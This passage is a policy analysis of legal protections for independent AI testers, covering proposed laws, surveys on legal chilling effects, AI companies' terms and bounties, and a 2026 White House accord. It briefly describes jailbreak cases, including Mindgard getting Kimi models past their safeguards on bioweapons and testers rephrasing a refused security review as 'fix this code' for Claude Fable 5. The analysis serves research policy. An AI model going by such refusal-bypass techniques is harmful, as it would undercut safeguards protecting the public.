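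### American proposals to require tests

In the United States, California has gone furthest toward outside testing without requiring it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers hire outside auditors every year. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, makes the largest developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did.

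U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without taking part.

The companies have since made their own proposals. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for frontier developers and put evaluators inside their labs. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

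| Measure | Who would test | What the government could do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Outsiders, if the developer wants them | Fine developers that don't make the required disclosures | In force since January 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | A federal program | Keep a system off the market until its developer takes part | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators, who would need no license | Block a model if it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Leaked in October 2026 |
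| Amodei's outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside the labs | Block risky training | Published in November 2026 |

Critics attacked the two Anthropic proposals from opposite sides. Safety advocates called the draft bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks dismissed Amodei's later plan as "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself.

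None of the duties in Amodei's outline would directly help a researcher with an ordinary account. If the law requires a developer to have its models tested, the developer can comply fully by hiring Apollo or METR and still ban other outside researchers. Legislators who also wanted testing by people the company didn't choose would have to write a separate protection for them.

### When the output is itself a crime

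Sexual images of children are the hardest case for outside testing of AI systems. After Grok's users made sexualized images of real women and children, an outside researcher might well have wanted to check whether xAI's fixes worked. The direct test would have been to ask Grok for a sexualized image of a child, but if the fixes had failed, Grok would have produced one and the researcher might have committed a serious crime.

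None of the protections described so far would protect her. The Justice Department's 2022 policy concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and these images fall under other statutes. A company can waive its own claims but not the state's. It also can't promise not to report her, because American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it. Federal law gives a defense to people who possess fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or hand them to the police. But it is a defense to possession, and it fits someone who came across an image much better than someone who set out to generate one.

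The Zulu researcher runs far less risk with her eleven answers. Federal law punishes people for sharing bomb-making instructions if they intend or know that someone will use them for a violent crime, and she is trying to prevent that.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images and had child-protection organizations verify the matches, so he didn't have to view the material himself. They confirmed more than 1,000 images. This method works only if the training data is public, and a model's training data is weak evidence of what the model will produce after a company adds safeguards.

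In November 2025 the British government proposed a change to the criminal law that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. The government argued that fear of prosecution had kept even developers from testing their own systems properly. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426.

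The case for legislation is strongest here, because no company policy or custom among researchers can make the test lawful. Yet few people would want Parliament to protect everyone who claimed to be testing. Each successful test produces an abusive image, perhaps one that resembles a real child, and somebody has to look at it, store it securely and destroy it. It is therefore reasonable to restrict these tests to a short list of authorized testers. The same restriction would be a poor model for tests of political bias or copied artwork, where the output harms nobody if the tester keeps it private.

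### Slow laws and large companies

Legal change takes years, while AI companies replace their leading models every few months. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but researchers could not apply for internal data until October 2025. Americans who lost the Section 1201 decision in 2024 will wait until late 2027 for the results of the next round.

Supporters can answer that the alternatives have been slow too, since software researchers waited a long time for companies to promise not to sue them. A law that describes conduct in general terms also doesn't need updating for each new model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dates from 1986 and still worries people who test chatbots, which shows that broad wording can last. A badly drafted protection could last just as long, so the law would need to be worded carefully.

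Sacks's complaint about capture applies mainly to required tests. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford audits more easily than a start-up can, and large companies have the lobbyists to influence who counts as a qualified evaluator. Anthropic's draft bill gives this worry some support, because it would have replaced some state laws with a federal rule that made it hard for the government to block a model. Legislators can limit the burden by applying the duty only to the largest developers, as California did. The objection is much weaker against a law that only protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, because such a law costs a small company almost nothing and large companies have little to gain from it.

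Vetting is a more serious problem for people who want the law to open companies to their critics. Whoever writes the criteria can exclude troublesome people, and a government could exclude its own critics. Article 40 guards against this better than a company's own access program does, because a regulator decides who gets access and the platform can't reject a researcher for her opinions. But its route to internal data still requires researchers to belong to a research organization. The Knight Institute's draft had no such requirement, so an AI law modeled on it could protect Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney kept suspending. Under a law modeled on Article 40's route to internal data, he would first have to find a research organization willing to take him on.

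## Whether restrictive terms deter research, misuse or neither

Reid Southen kept testing Midjourney even though the company kept closing his accounts. If most testers are like him, better terms would make their work cheaper and less unpleasant but wouldn't lead to much more of it. If many others gave up before they started, some flaws are not being found. Companies face a similar question about attackers, because relaxing a rule that stops few of them would do little harm.

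### What testers can say about people who gave up

The 2024 safe harbor paper is still the main evidence about AI. Longpre and colleagues identified six problems from their own and their colleagues' experiences. Only three are chilling effects: researchers avoided some tests, held back findings and chose safer topics. A company that promised never to punish testers could still leave the other problems in place, for example by ignoring their applications or refusing to show them the inside of its model.

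The paper's informal sample left out anyone who had given up, so it can't show how common the fear is. Active testers would describe the same worries whether few or many of their colleagues had quit. The sample could also exaggerate the problem, since people who have lost an account have more reason than most to campaign about it.

The authors also concede that OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax", even though many researchers were nervous about testing its models. Lax enforcement can still make researchers nervous, because they hear about a colleague who lost an account but can't tell how many people OpenAI took no action against.

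### Midjourney and the New York Times

Southen published his findings about Midjourney in January 2024 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. Longpre and colleagues describe Midjourney as the most prolific of the companies known to have suspended testers. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. Midjourney added penalties to its terms, including legal action, and Longpre and colleagues say these applied to this kind of research.

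Midjourney did nearly everything short of suing Southen, and the findings still came out. But he is an artist who was exposing the copying of other artists' work, so he had an unusually strong reason to keep paying for new accounts. A doctoral student who needed Midjourney for her thesis might well have stopped after the first suspension. Southen co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this account gives only his side.

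OpenAI's claim that the *New York Times* had hacked its model is weaker evidence of legal risk than it sounds, because OpenAI was defending itself in a lawsuit that the newspaper had started and didn't sue anyone for testing. Still, OpenAI called prompting "hacking" in a court filing, which gives researchers some reason to wonder how it would describe their own testing.

### Counting the fear in software security

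Security researchers have faced legal threats for much longer, and several groups have tried to count them. NTIA's *2016 Vulnerability Management & Disclosure* (2016) reports a survey by a working group the agency convened. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had posted on mailing lists about vulnerabilities. The most recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), relied on volunteers who answered an online call.

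| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2016 | 414 security researchers | Does the threat of legal action affect how you disclose a flaw? | 60% were concerned about it |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 vulnerability researchers | Have legal concerns made you leave a particular target alone? | Over 38% agreed |
| The same | The same | Has anyone threatened you with legal action, or sued you? | 22% had received a threat; two people had been sued |
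| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists | Have you received a legal threat, and did you change or retract your work? | 52% of the researchers had received one; 63% of all those threatened changed nothing |

The NTIA's 60% figure is the best known and probably the least useful here. Nextgov's *What Hackers Want More Than Cash When They Report Bugs* (2016) explains that these respondents would consider not working with a company to fix a flaw. They had already found the flaw, so their answers are weak evidence about research that never happened. About 92% practiced some form of coordinated disclosure despite their fears. The working group's report, quoted in Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*, concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but might change how researchers disclose.

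Gamero-Garrido and colleagues addressed deterrence more directly by asking about research people had decided against. They mixed the legal reason with four others, such as a lack of data or computing equipment, to avoid leading respondents. People were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. About a quarter of all respondents said that fear of legal action had made them change or drop a project, and one had "sat on a vuln for a decade". But nearly a third of those who had feared legal action said it had never kept them from a target.

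These numbers are uncertain because only 8% of the 1,369 people invited finished the survey, and a mailing list is likely to miss people who have left the field.

The same team also had four researchers ask 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product. Of the 53 companies that the team could fairly count, 15 agreed, five refused, and 33 never answered or let the conversation lapse. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from two of 20. Most of the companies that agreed wanted advance warning of the findings, and four wanted editorial control. Three other researchers agreed to take part in the study but withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from the companies.

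Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, help separate the effect of contracts from the effect of hacking laws, which the evidence above does not do. They interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that contract law was by far the most frequently cited source of risk, ahead of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some people had abandoned projects. Others had kept flaws to themselves, and a stranger offered one of them a large sum for their collection of flaws and their silence.

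Park and Thomas chose to interview people who had faced legal risk, so their interviews can't show how many researchers never face it. But they suggest that much depends on having a lawyer. Researchers without one have to guess which threats are serious, and one lawyer told Park and Thomas that merely appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company back down.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The software surveys are mostly about lawsuits, since a manufacturer might sue someone who tested its camera in 2017 but could hardly take the camera back. AI companies are known to have punished testers by suspending them, and nobody has run a comparable survey about suspension.

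### AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

In the clearest recent case of deterrence, no company threatened the researchers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how the wording of instructions affects the flaws testers find. The researchers had authorized access to one company's closed models and asked several other companies for permission to attack theirs. None replied, so the researchers did not attack those models. They instead ran 22,500 attacks on five openly available models and listed the narrower choice of models as a limitation.

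Several of the researchers work at Google and others at Carnegie Mellon University, so they had connections. A bolder team might have gone ahead and faced no consequences. The loss was also only partial, since they answered their question for the models they could use.

The same paper contains some evidence against a severe chilling effect. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Plenty of people are clearly testing AI systems, though many may be using open models or have a company's permission.

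Suspensions have continued, but the best-documented one involves someone who was using a model for security research rather than testing the model itself. On October 23, 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a researcher known as log4j, who two days earlier had described how to take full control of a Samsung television. The Vietnamese news site CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's email gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and included a button for appeals. The researcher claimed to have lost about $500 and denied ever using OpenAI's tools to look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which activity led to the ban.

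Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said users shouldn't lose their accounts just for taking devices apart. He said such blocks were largely accidental and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* also quotes Matt Brown, a security consultant who had met similar restrictions. They were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and other models, and he had used an open model to find hidden commands in a gas monitor. Brown kept doing research, but he has less reason to use the companies' products, which makes him less likely to notice their flaws.

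Some rules have become stricter. The social network X changed its terms, effective January 15, 2026, to forbid "jailbreaking" by name, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). PiunikaWeb also reported that Reddit had closed a forum where people traded ways to jailbreak ChatGPT. The closure probably hindered pranksters, attackers and researchers.

Other testers have published without visible trouble. In July 2026, Mindgard, a security company, got past the safeguards of two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot and had them discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Moonshot answered that it welcomed third-party testing, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Moonshot would have had difficulty stopping such tests anyway, because people can download Kimi and run it on their own computers.

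No AI company sued a tester in any of these recent cases. The obstacles were unanswered email, automated enforcement and rules that a careful person would take literally. A promise not to sue would not have helped log4j, and it might have helped Feffer's team only because it would have counted as the permission they were waiting for.

### What stops attackers

One of the researchers in the Park and Thomas study said that real adversaries will not read the terms of service and decide to behave. OpenAI's reports on misuse are consistent with this. In February 2026 the company described a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to run a fake dating service and probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Other accounts posed as law firms to target previous fraud victims. One user with links to Chinese law enforcement had worked on a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according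 to The News International's *‘From dating scams to fake lawyers’*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that in August OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that it tied to a pro-Russia operation.

All of these people had accepted terms that forbade what they did. But the reports, like the conversations behind the 2024 paper, cover only people whom the rules didn't deter. Nobody knows how many casual users were put off by seeing "jailbreaking" in a list of banned activities. The number is probably small, and even smaller among people with a serious plan to hurt someone.

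Unlike terms of service, bans and filters work even on people who ignore the rules. A banned scammer has to find another account, and perhaps another phone number and credit card. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much time bans add to an attack. One red team looks for jailbreaks without losing its accounts, while a second looks for ways around the company's identity checks. The developer then adds the time bans would have taken up to the first team's total. If a working jailbreak takes 20 hours to find and would trigger three bans that each take two hours to get around, the attacker needs 26 hours instead of 20. The extra six hours would stop only an impatient attacker.

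A company loses some of those extra hours by offering a technical safe harbor if attackers can pass themselves off as testers, but it loses none by offering a legal one.

Bans also hit innocent people, especially on topics that attract mostly honest users. OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to detect scams three times as often as to create them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT*. If that is right, a filter that flagged every conversation about scams would catch three people protecting themselves for each scammer.

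### Two borderline cases

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) called the proposed rules for testers "verifiable" and argued that they would not protect malicious use. A company can check whether a single test followed most of these rules, but it is harder to check what a tester has left out. An attacker who found ten jailbreaks could report one, keep the other nine and still appear to comply.

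In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked life scientists whose work with Claude might have contributed to a biological weapon. It didn't know whether that was their intent, since much of the same biology is useful for vaccines. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that they had evaded Anthropic's regional limits and obscured the purpose of their work. One had connected through computers in the United States and used an automatically generated account.

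If one of them had later claimed to be testing Claude's safeguards, the 2024 rules would have settled the matter quickly, because she would have needed to report what she found. If she was really working on a vaccine, the rules would not have helped her, because they protect research on a model and she was using the model to research something else.

Anthropic's reliance on concealment as a warning sign was reasonable given the stakes, but honest researchers hide too. Some respondents to a survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had released their findings anonymously because they feared legal trouble. A researcher told Doe and Whittaker, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." A tester who returns under a new name after a suspension looks much like someone evading a ban for worse reasons. Clear permission to test would make concealment a better warning sign, since honest testers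 would have less reason to hide.

In the other case, in June 2026, testers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities and asked for a security review, which the model refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did, and after a few more steps it also wrote scripts to test the repairs. The US government treated this as a jailbreak and blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who had read the underlying report, said that no jailbreak had occurred. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, her reason was that security staff find, fix and test vulnerabilities every day.

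Judging conduct afterward works well for the testers here. They used known flaws, and nothing suggests that they attacked anyone. It doesn't help with the next person who types the same request, because she could be repairing her own software or trying to break into somebody else's. No rule about testers' behavior can settle the disagreement, which was over whether the model's answer was a flaw at all.

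The episode also shows that reprisals can come from the government as well as from companies. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration cast the security researcher Anthropic had brought in to assess the problem as a "radical Democrat", which better terms of service would not have prevented.

### A study that could settle it

Measuring deterrence would require a sample of people who could test AI systems, whether or not they ever had. A university could recruit 600 graduate students, journalists and artists and get a company to divide them at random into three groups. The first would work under the ordinary terms. The second would get a written promise that the company would not sue. The third would get that promise and a guarantee that their accounts would stay open while an independent reviewer examined any alarm they triggered.

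After six months, the researchers would count the tests each group had started, the subjects it had chosen and the flaws it had reported. If the second group did much more than the first, fear of lawsuits was holding people back. If only the third group did more, the main problem was suspension. If all three groups did about the same, the terms were deterring few people, and campaigners could better spend their time on access or on getting flaws fixed.

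Measuring how much misuse looser terms would allow requires a separate test, because volunteers for a university study are unlikely to be criminals. The company could hire people to pose as researchers while pursuing a harmful goal, mix them in with real applicants and count how many its reviewers approve. It could combine that figure with how long bans normally delay an attacker.

HackerOne's customers can adopt its AI safe harbor at different times, which allows an easier but rougher comparison. A rise in reports after each company adopted it would suggest that restrictive terms had deterred research, although companies that adopt it are probably friendlier to researchers to begin with. OpenAI could help sooner by publishing how many accounts it closes for "Cyber Abuse" and how many it restores on appeal. As of late October 2026, it had released no such figures.

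## Whether companies change their terms when asked

Campaigners have been asking companies to relax their terms since 2018, starting with Facebook and later across the AI industry. Most companies refused, didn't answer or offered something narrower. A few made some change, and comparing them with the rest helps explain what leads a company to change.

### Facebook, 2018 to 2021

On August 6, 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote to Facebook on behalf of five journalists and researchers whose work the company's terms obstructed. The terms banned scraping (the automated collection of public information) and temporary test accounts, which let researchers see what Facebook shows to different kinds of people. Anyone who used these tools risked losing their account and being sued for breach of contract. They also risked criminal charges, because some courts then applied the Computer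 Fraud and Abuse Act to people who broke a website's terms.

The institute sent Facebook a draft amendment along with the letter. A project would qualify if it aimed to inform the public about matters of public concern and protected users' privacy. Researchers could not mislead users about the purpose of their work, or sell or transfer the data, according to CJR's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook’s rules?* (2018). Jameel Jaffer, the institute's director, told Nieman Lab (2018) that Facebook would decide which projects met these conditions. AI researchers asked for more six years later, when they insisted that companies must not be the sole judges of good faith.

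The institute knew of no case in which Facebook had sued a journalist or researcher for breaking its terms. But Facebook had told several of them to stop, and others had dropped projects for fear of being sued. Kashmir Hill, one of the five, had helped build a tool at Gizmodo that let people track the friends Facebook suggested to them. Facebook objected that users had to type their passwords into the tool and told Gizmodo to take it off GitHub within a week. Gizmodo still had it online when the institute sent its letter.

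Campbell Brown, Facebook's head of news partnerships, conceded that the company's rules "sometimes get in the way of this work". She said Facebook strictly limited how others could use personal information. She suggested that journalists use Facebook's CrowdTangle tool and a data service for political ads that the company was about to launch.

Facebook had good reason to be nervous about privacy in 2018. Earlier that year the public had learned that an academic had used a quiz app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The institute's amendment would have forbidden that transfer, but he had made it even though Facebook's existing rules already forbade it.

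Facebook and the institute were still negotiating in June 2019, when more than 200 researchers signed a letter supporting the amendment. Facebook had claimed researchers could get the data they needed through other channels. "This is mainly not true," the signers replied, as quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *More than 200 Researchers Support Knight Institute Call to Facilitate Research* (2019). Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist who signed, explained that because Facebook shows each person something different, researchers can't study much of it rigorously without automated collection, test accounts or large numbers of volunteers. Facebook ultimately rejected the amendment.

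Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University were already relying on volunteers, who used a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook and sent them to the researchers. On October 16, 2020, Facebook sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop using it. On August 3, 2021, it closed their accounts. The closures came hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying the spread of disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research*. The institute represents both researchers, so this is their account.

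Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy, in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could no longer claim that the order required it to act, though it may still have believed that the extension was risky.

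Three years of letters and meetings had not led to an amendment. They hadn't led to the alternatives Brown recommended either, since Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

### Seven AI companies after the 2024 letter

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was one of the five people behind the Facebook request and later co-wrote the 2024 safe harbor paper. The second attempt was more successful at first. When Longpre and colleagues published the open letter, they reported that OpenAI had added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to the work its safe harbor covered after reading an early draft.

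OpenAI is the clearest case of an AI company changing its terms because someone asked. Only the campaigners have said that the request led to the change, and they have an interest in reporting success, but they also criticized the result. By February 2025, Klyman and colleagues were writing that OpenAI protected academic safety research only "in some limited cases". Limiting protection to academic research is also a problem for people like Reid Southen, who doesn't work at a university.

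The table compares the seven companies' positions in early 2024 with the latest position known for each.

| Company | Protection for testers in early 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | Pays for some safety reports since March 2026; usage policies of November 2026 forbid "unsolicited safety testing" |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Still reserved sole discretion in May 2026; forbids jailbreaking without its authorization as of November 2026 |
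| Google | None | Terms of November 2025 would still prohibit independent tests of guardrails |
| Meta | Security and privacy research, at its sole discretion | Still reserved sole discretion in February 2025 |
| Cohere | Stress testing allowed, but no legal promise | The same in February 2025 |
| Midjourney | None | Had disclosed no policy on suing good-faith testers by late 2025 |
| Inflection | None | No change known |

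In 2024, a few months after the paper came out, Anthropic started paying for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Klyman and colleagues point out that this came after their paper but don't claim to have caused it. Anthropic had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would encourage outsiders to report flaws, and that promise could explain the program equally well.

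OpenAI followed on March 25, 2026, with a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, which it presented as a complement to its security bounty (OpenAI, 2026). In a submission published as part of the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI also wrote that it permits and encourages responsible red teaming by good-faith security researchers through its bug bounty program.

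Since 2024, both companies have given outsiders more ways to report flaws and get paid for them, but both still prohibit testing without permission. The changes help researchers who find the kinds of flaws the companies want to pay for, but leave the researcher with the 200 Zulu requests in roughly the same position as before.

Less than a year after the open letter, Klyman and colleagues wrote that policymakers should require safe harbors if companies did not adopt them voluntarily.

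### What sixteen companies did with a promise

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies made commitments to the White House that included giving outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. All 16 had already agreed to the request, so the question is whether they acted on it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The researchers searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence that the company had done what the question asked. Two of them scored every answer independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements.

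The researchers asked two questions about reports from outsiders: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws, and whether its existing bug bounties included AI systems. The average score was 34.4% (11 of a possible 32 points), compared with 53% for all eight commitments together. Eight companies scored zero, so three of the other eight must have earned both points and five must have earned one.

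A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have done more than it published. This is a serious limitation for subjects like protecting models from theft, where secrecy can be sensible. It matters less for bounties, because a company that wants strangers to send in reports has to tell them so. But the scores are now two years old and leave out later programs such as OpenAI's safety bounty.

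OpenAI was one of the companies with full marks. This was possible because Wang and colleagues based their questions on the wording of the commitment, which covers rewards but not permission to test. A company could fully keep the commitment and still ban anyone who tested its chatbot without an invitation.

It is also hard to know how much the pledge changed. Some companies already had bounties, and FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) notes that they may not have acted only because of the White House. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to their commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The White House had never set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

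### Asking for information

Companies have sometimes cooperated more when researchers asked for information rather than permission. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a ranking that scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. Several of its authors also wrote the safe harbor paper, so they aren't neutral about what companies should do for researchers.

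In 2024 the team asked developers to submit reports about themselves, and 14 did. These companies published something new on an average of more than 16 of the 100 points, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. In 2025 the average score rose by almost ten points after the team sent companies their provisional scores and discussed them.

Protection against the theft of AI models is a more specific example. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 White House signers had published nothing that earned a point in this area by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two groups include different companies, so comparing them exaggerates the improvement, but some companies did publish more because researchers asked.

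The effect seems to be weakening. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report. One that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The average score fell to about 40, partly because the team had replaced more than half of the questions and made others harder.

One of the new questions was whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who evaluate its models in good faith. It is one of seven about what happens after a model's release, including bug bounties, disclosure policies and incident reporting.

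| Points out of seven | Companies |
|---|---|
| 7 | IBM |
| 6 | Writer |
| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 3 | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

IBM earned every point, so it must have disclosed its policy on suing testers, while the four companies with no points had not disclosed theirs. Even IBM's point is little evidence of how it handles suspensions, because the question covers only legal action. Testers also don't need an account that IBM could close, because they can download Granite, the IBM model that the team assessed.

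### Ready-made wording

Companies sometimes refuse a request because they would have to draft new terms and get their lawyers to approve them. HackerOne's AI safe harbor removed most of that work in January 2026, but by early December no leading AI developer was known to have adopted it.

The record of HackerOne's older statement on security research suggests that companies will be slow to adopt the AI statement, which asks more of them. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the makers of pwnkit, an automated tool for finding security flaws, covers the 590 HackerOne programs that a researcher's account could see on May 6, 2026. It reports that 171 of them, or 29%, had adopted the security statement, which had been available since 2022. The organizations behind all 590 programs had already set up a channel for reports from outside hackers.

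Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, so the effort of drafting new terms can't have been the obstacle. Yet the bounty policy it published four months after the AI statement came out still excluded jailbreaks and let Anthropic alone decide whether researchers had acted in good faith.

A company can also adopt a safe harbor and still make large tests impossible. Of the 590 programs, 131 banned automated tools, another 198 discouraged them or asked people to go slowly, and only two explicitly allowed them. The restrictions mostly exist to keep security scanners from overloading a website or sending its staff too many bad reports. But measuring how often a safeguard fails may take thousands of requests, which is too many for a researcher to type by hand.

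### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of voluntary promises. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four main steps, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company should:

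- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

None of these steps changes the terms for people the companies haven't chosen. The accord is the latest test of whether a voluntary promise can bind companies.

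Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight. Several signers had already promised to admit independent evaluators. Critics quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* objected to its vague wording and to trusting companies to police themselves.

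There is more supervision than in 2023. Trump said a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signers, and the White House announced several deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for introducing controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They made a weaker promise about board oversight, saying they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

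Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise and that the public be able to verify them. The accord is now fairly precise about some steps, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It does much worse on verification. A company's own staff, an auditor it hires and members of its board will check the controls, and the auditor's findings go to the board. Evaluators told NPR that there is no standard for what their reports must include. The agreement has no legal force, so the government can follow up but can't fine a company for breaking it.

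### Why requests fail

Privacy is the weakest explanation for companies' refusals. Facebook gave it as a reason, but the regulator that Facebook cited disagreed, and the institute's amendment protected users' data. Someone who tests a chatbot from her own account usually handles only her own data. If privacy had been the main obstacle, AI companies should have been much more willing to agree than Facebook was.

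Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation, especially in copyright. If a tester shows that an image generator copies protected pictures, the owners of those pictures can use the result in court. Midjourney threatened users over copyright, and Meta's license for Llama 2 cut off anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, as Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024. Legal risk may well explain Midjourney's behavior, but it didn't stop OpenAI from widening its limited safe harbor in January 2024, only weeks after the *New York Times* had sued it for copyright infringement.

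Companies that refuse to change their terms also tend to point to some other channel. Facebook recommended CrowdTangle, and AI companies can now cite bounties, access programs and on-site evaluators. Judging by the early 2024 comparison of seven companies, these substitutes do not make companies less willing to open their terms. OpenAI had both a bounty and a researcher access program, and it gave outside testers the broadest legal protection of the seven. Midjourney and Inflection had neither and offered no protection.

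Vague wording and a lack of monitoring help explain why companies do so little after they agree to a request, as many did with their White House pledges. They can't explain why companies turn a request down, since the Knight Institute and the 2024 paper both supplied specific text. Monitoring looks more important than wording. The pledge to set up a bounty was clear, yet for half of the signers there was no public evidence of any action on it. Nobody in government was checking, and the transparency index shows that at least some companies publish more when outsiders check and rank them.

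Companies' desire to keep control is a better explanation, though the Facebook case complicates it. Jaffer was willing to let Facebook decide which projects qualified, and Facebook still refused. AI companies have been more willing to make concessions that they can interpret or withdraw. OpenAI protects "academic" safety research without defining it clearly, Anthropic has the final say on what counts as good faith, and companies set the scope of every bounty. A company that wants to keep control will accept reports from outsiders much more readily than a rule that could bind it when a report is embarrassing.

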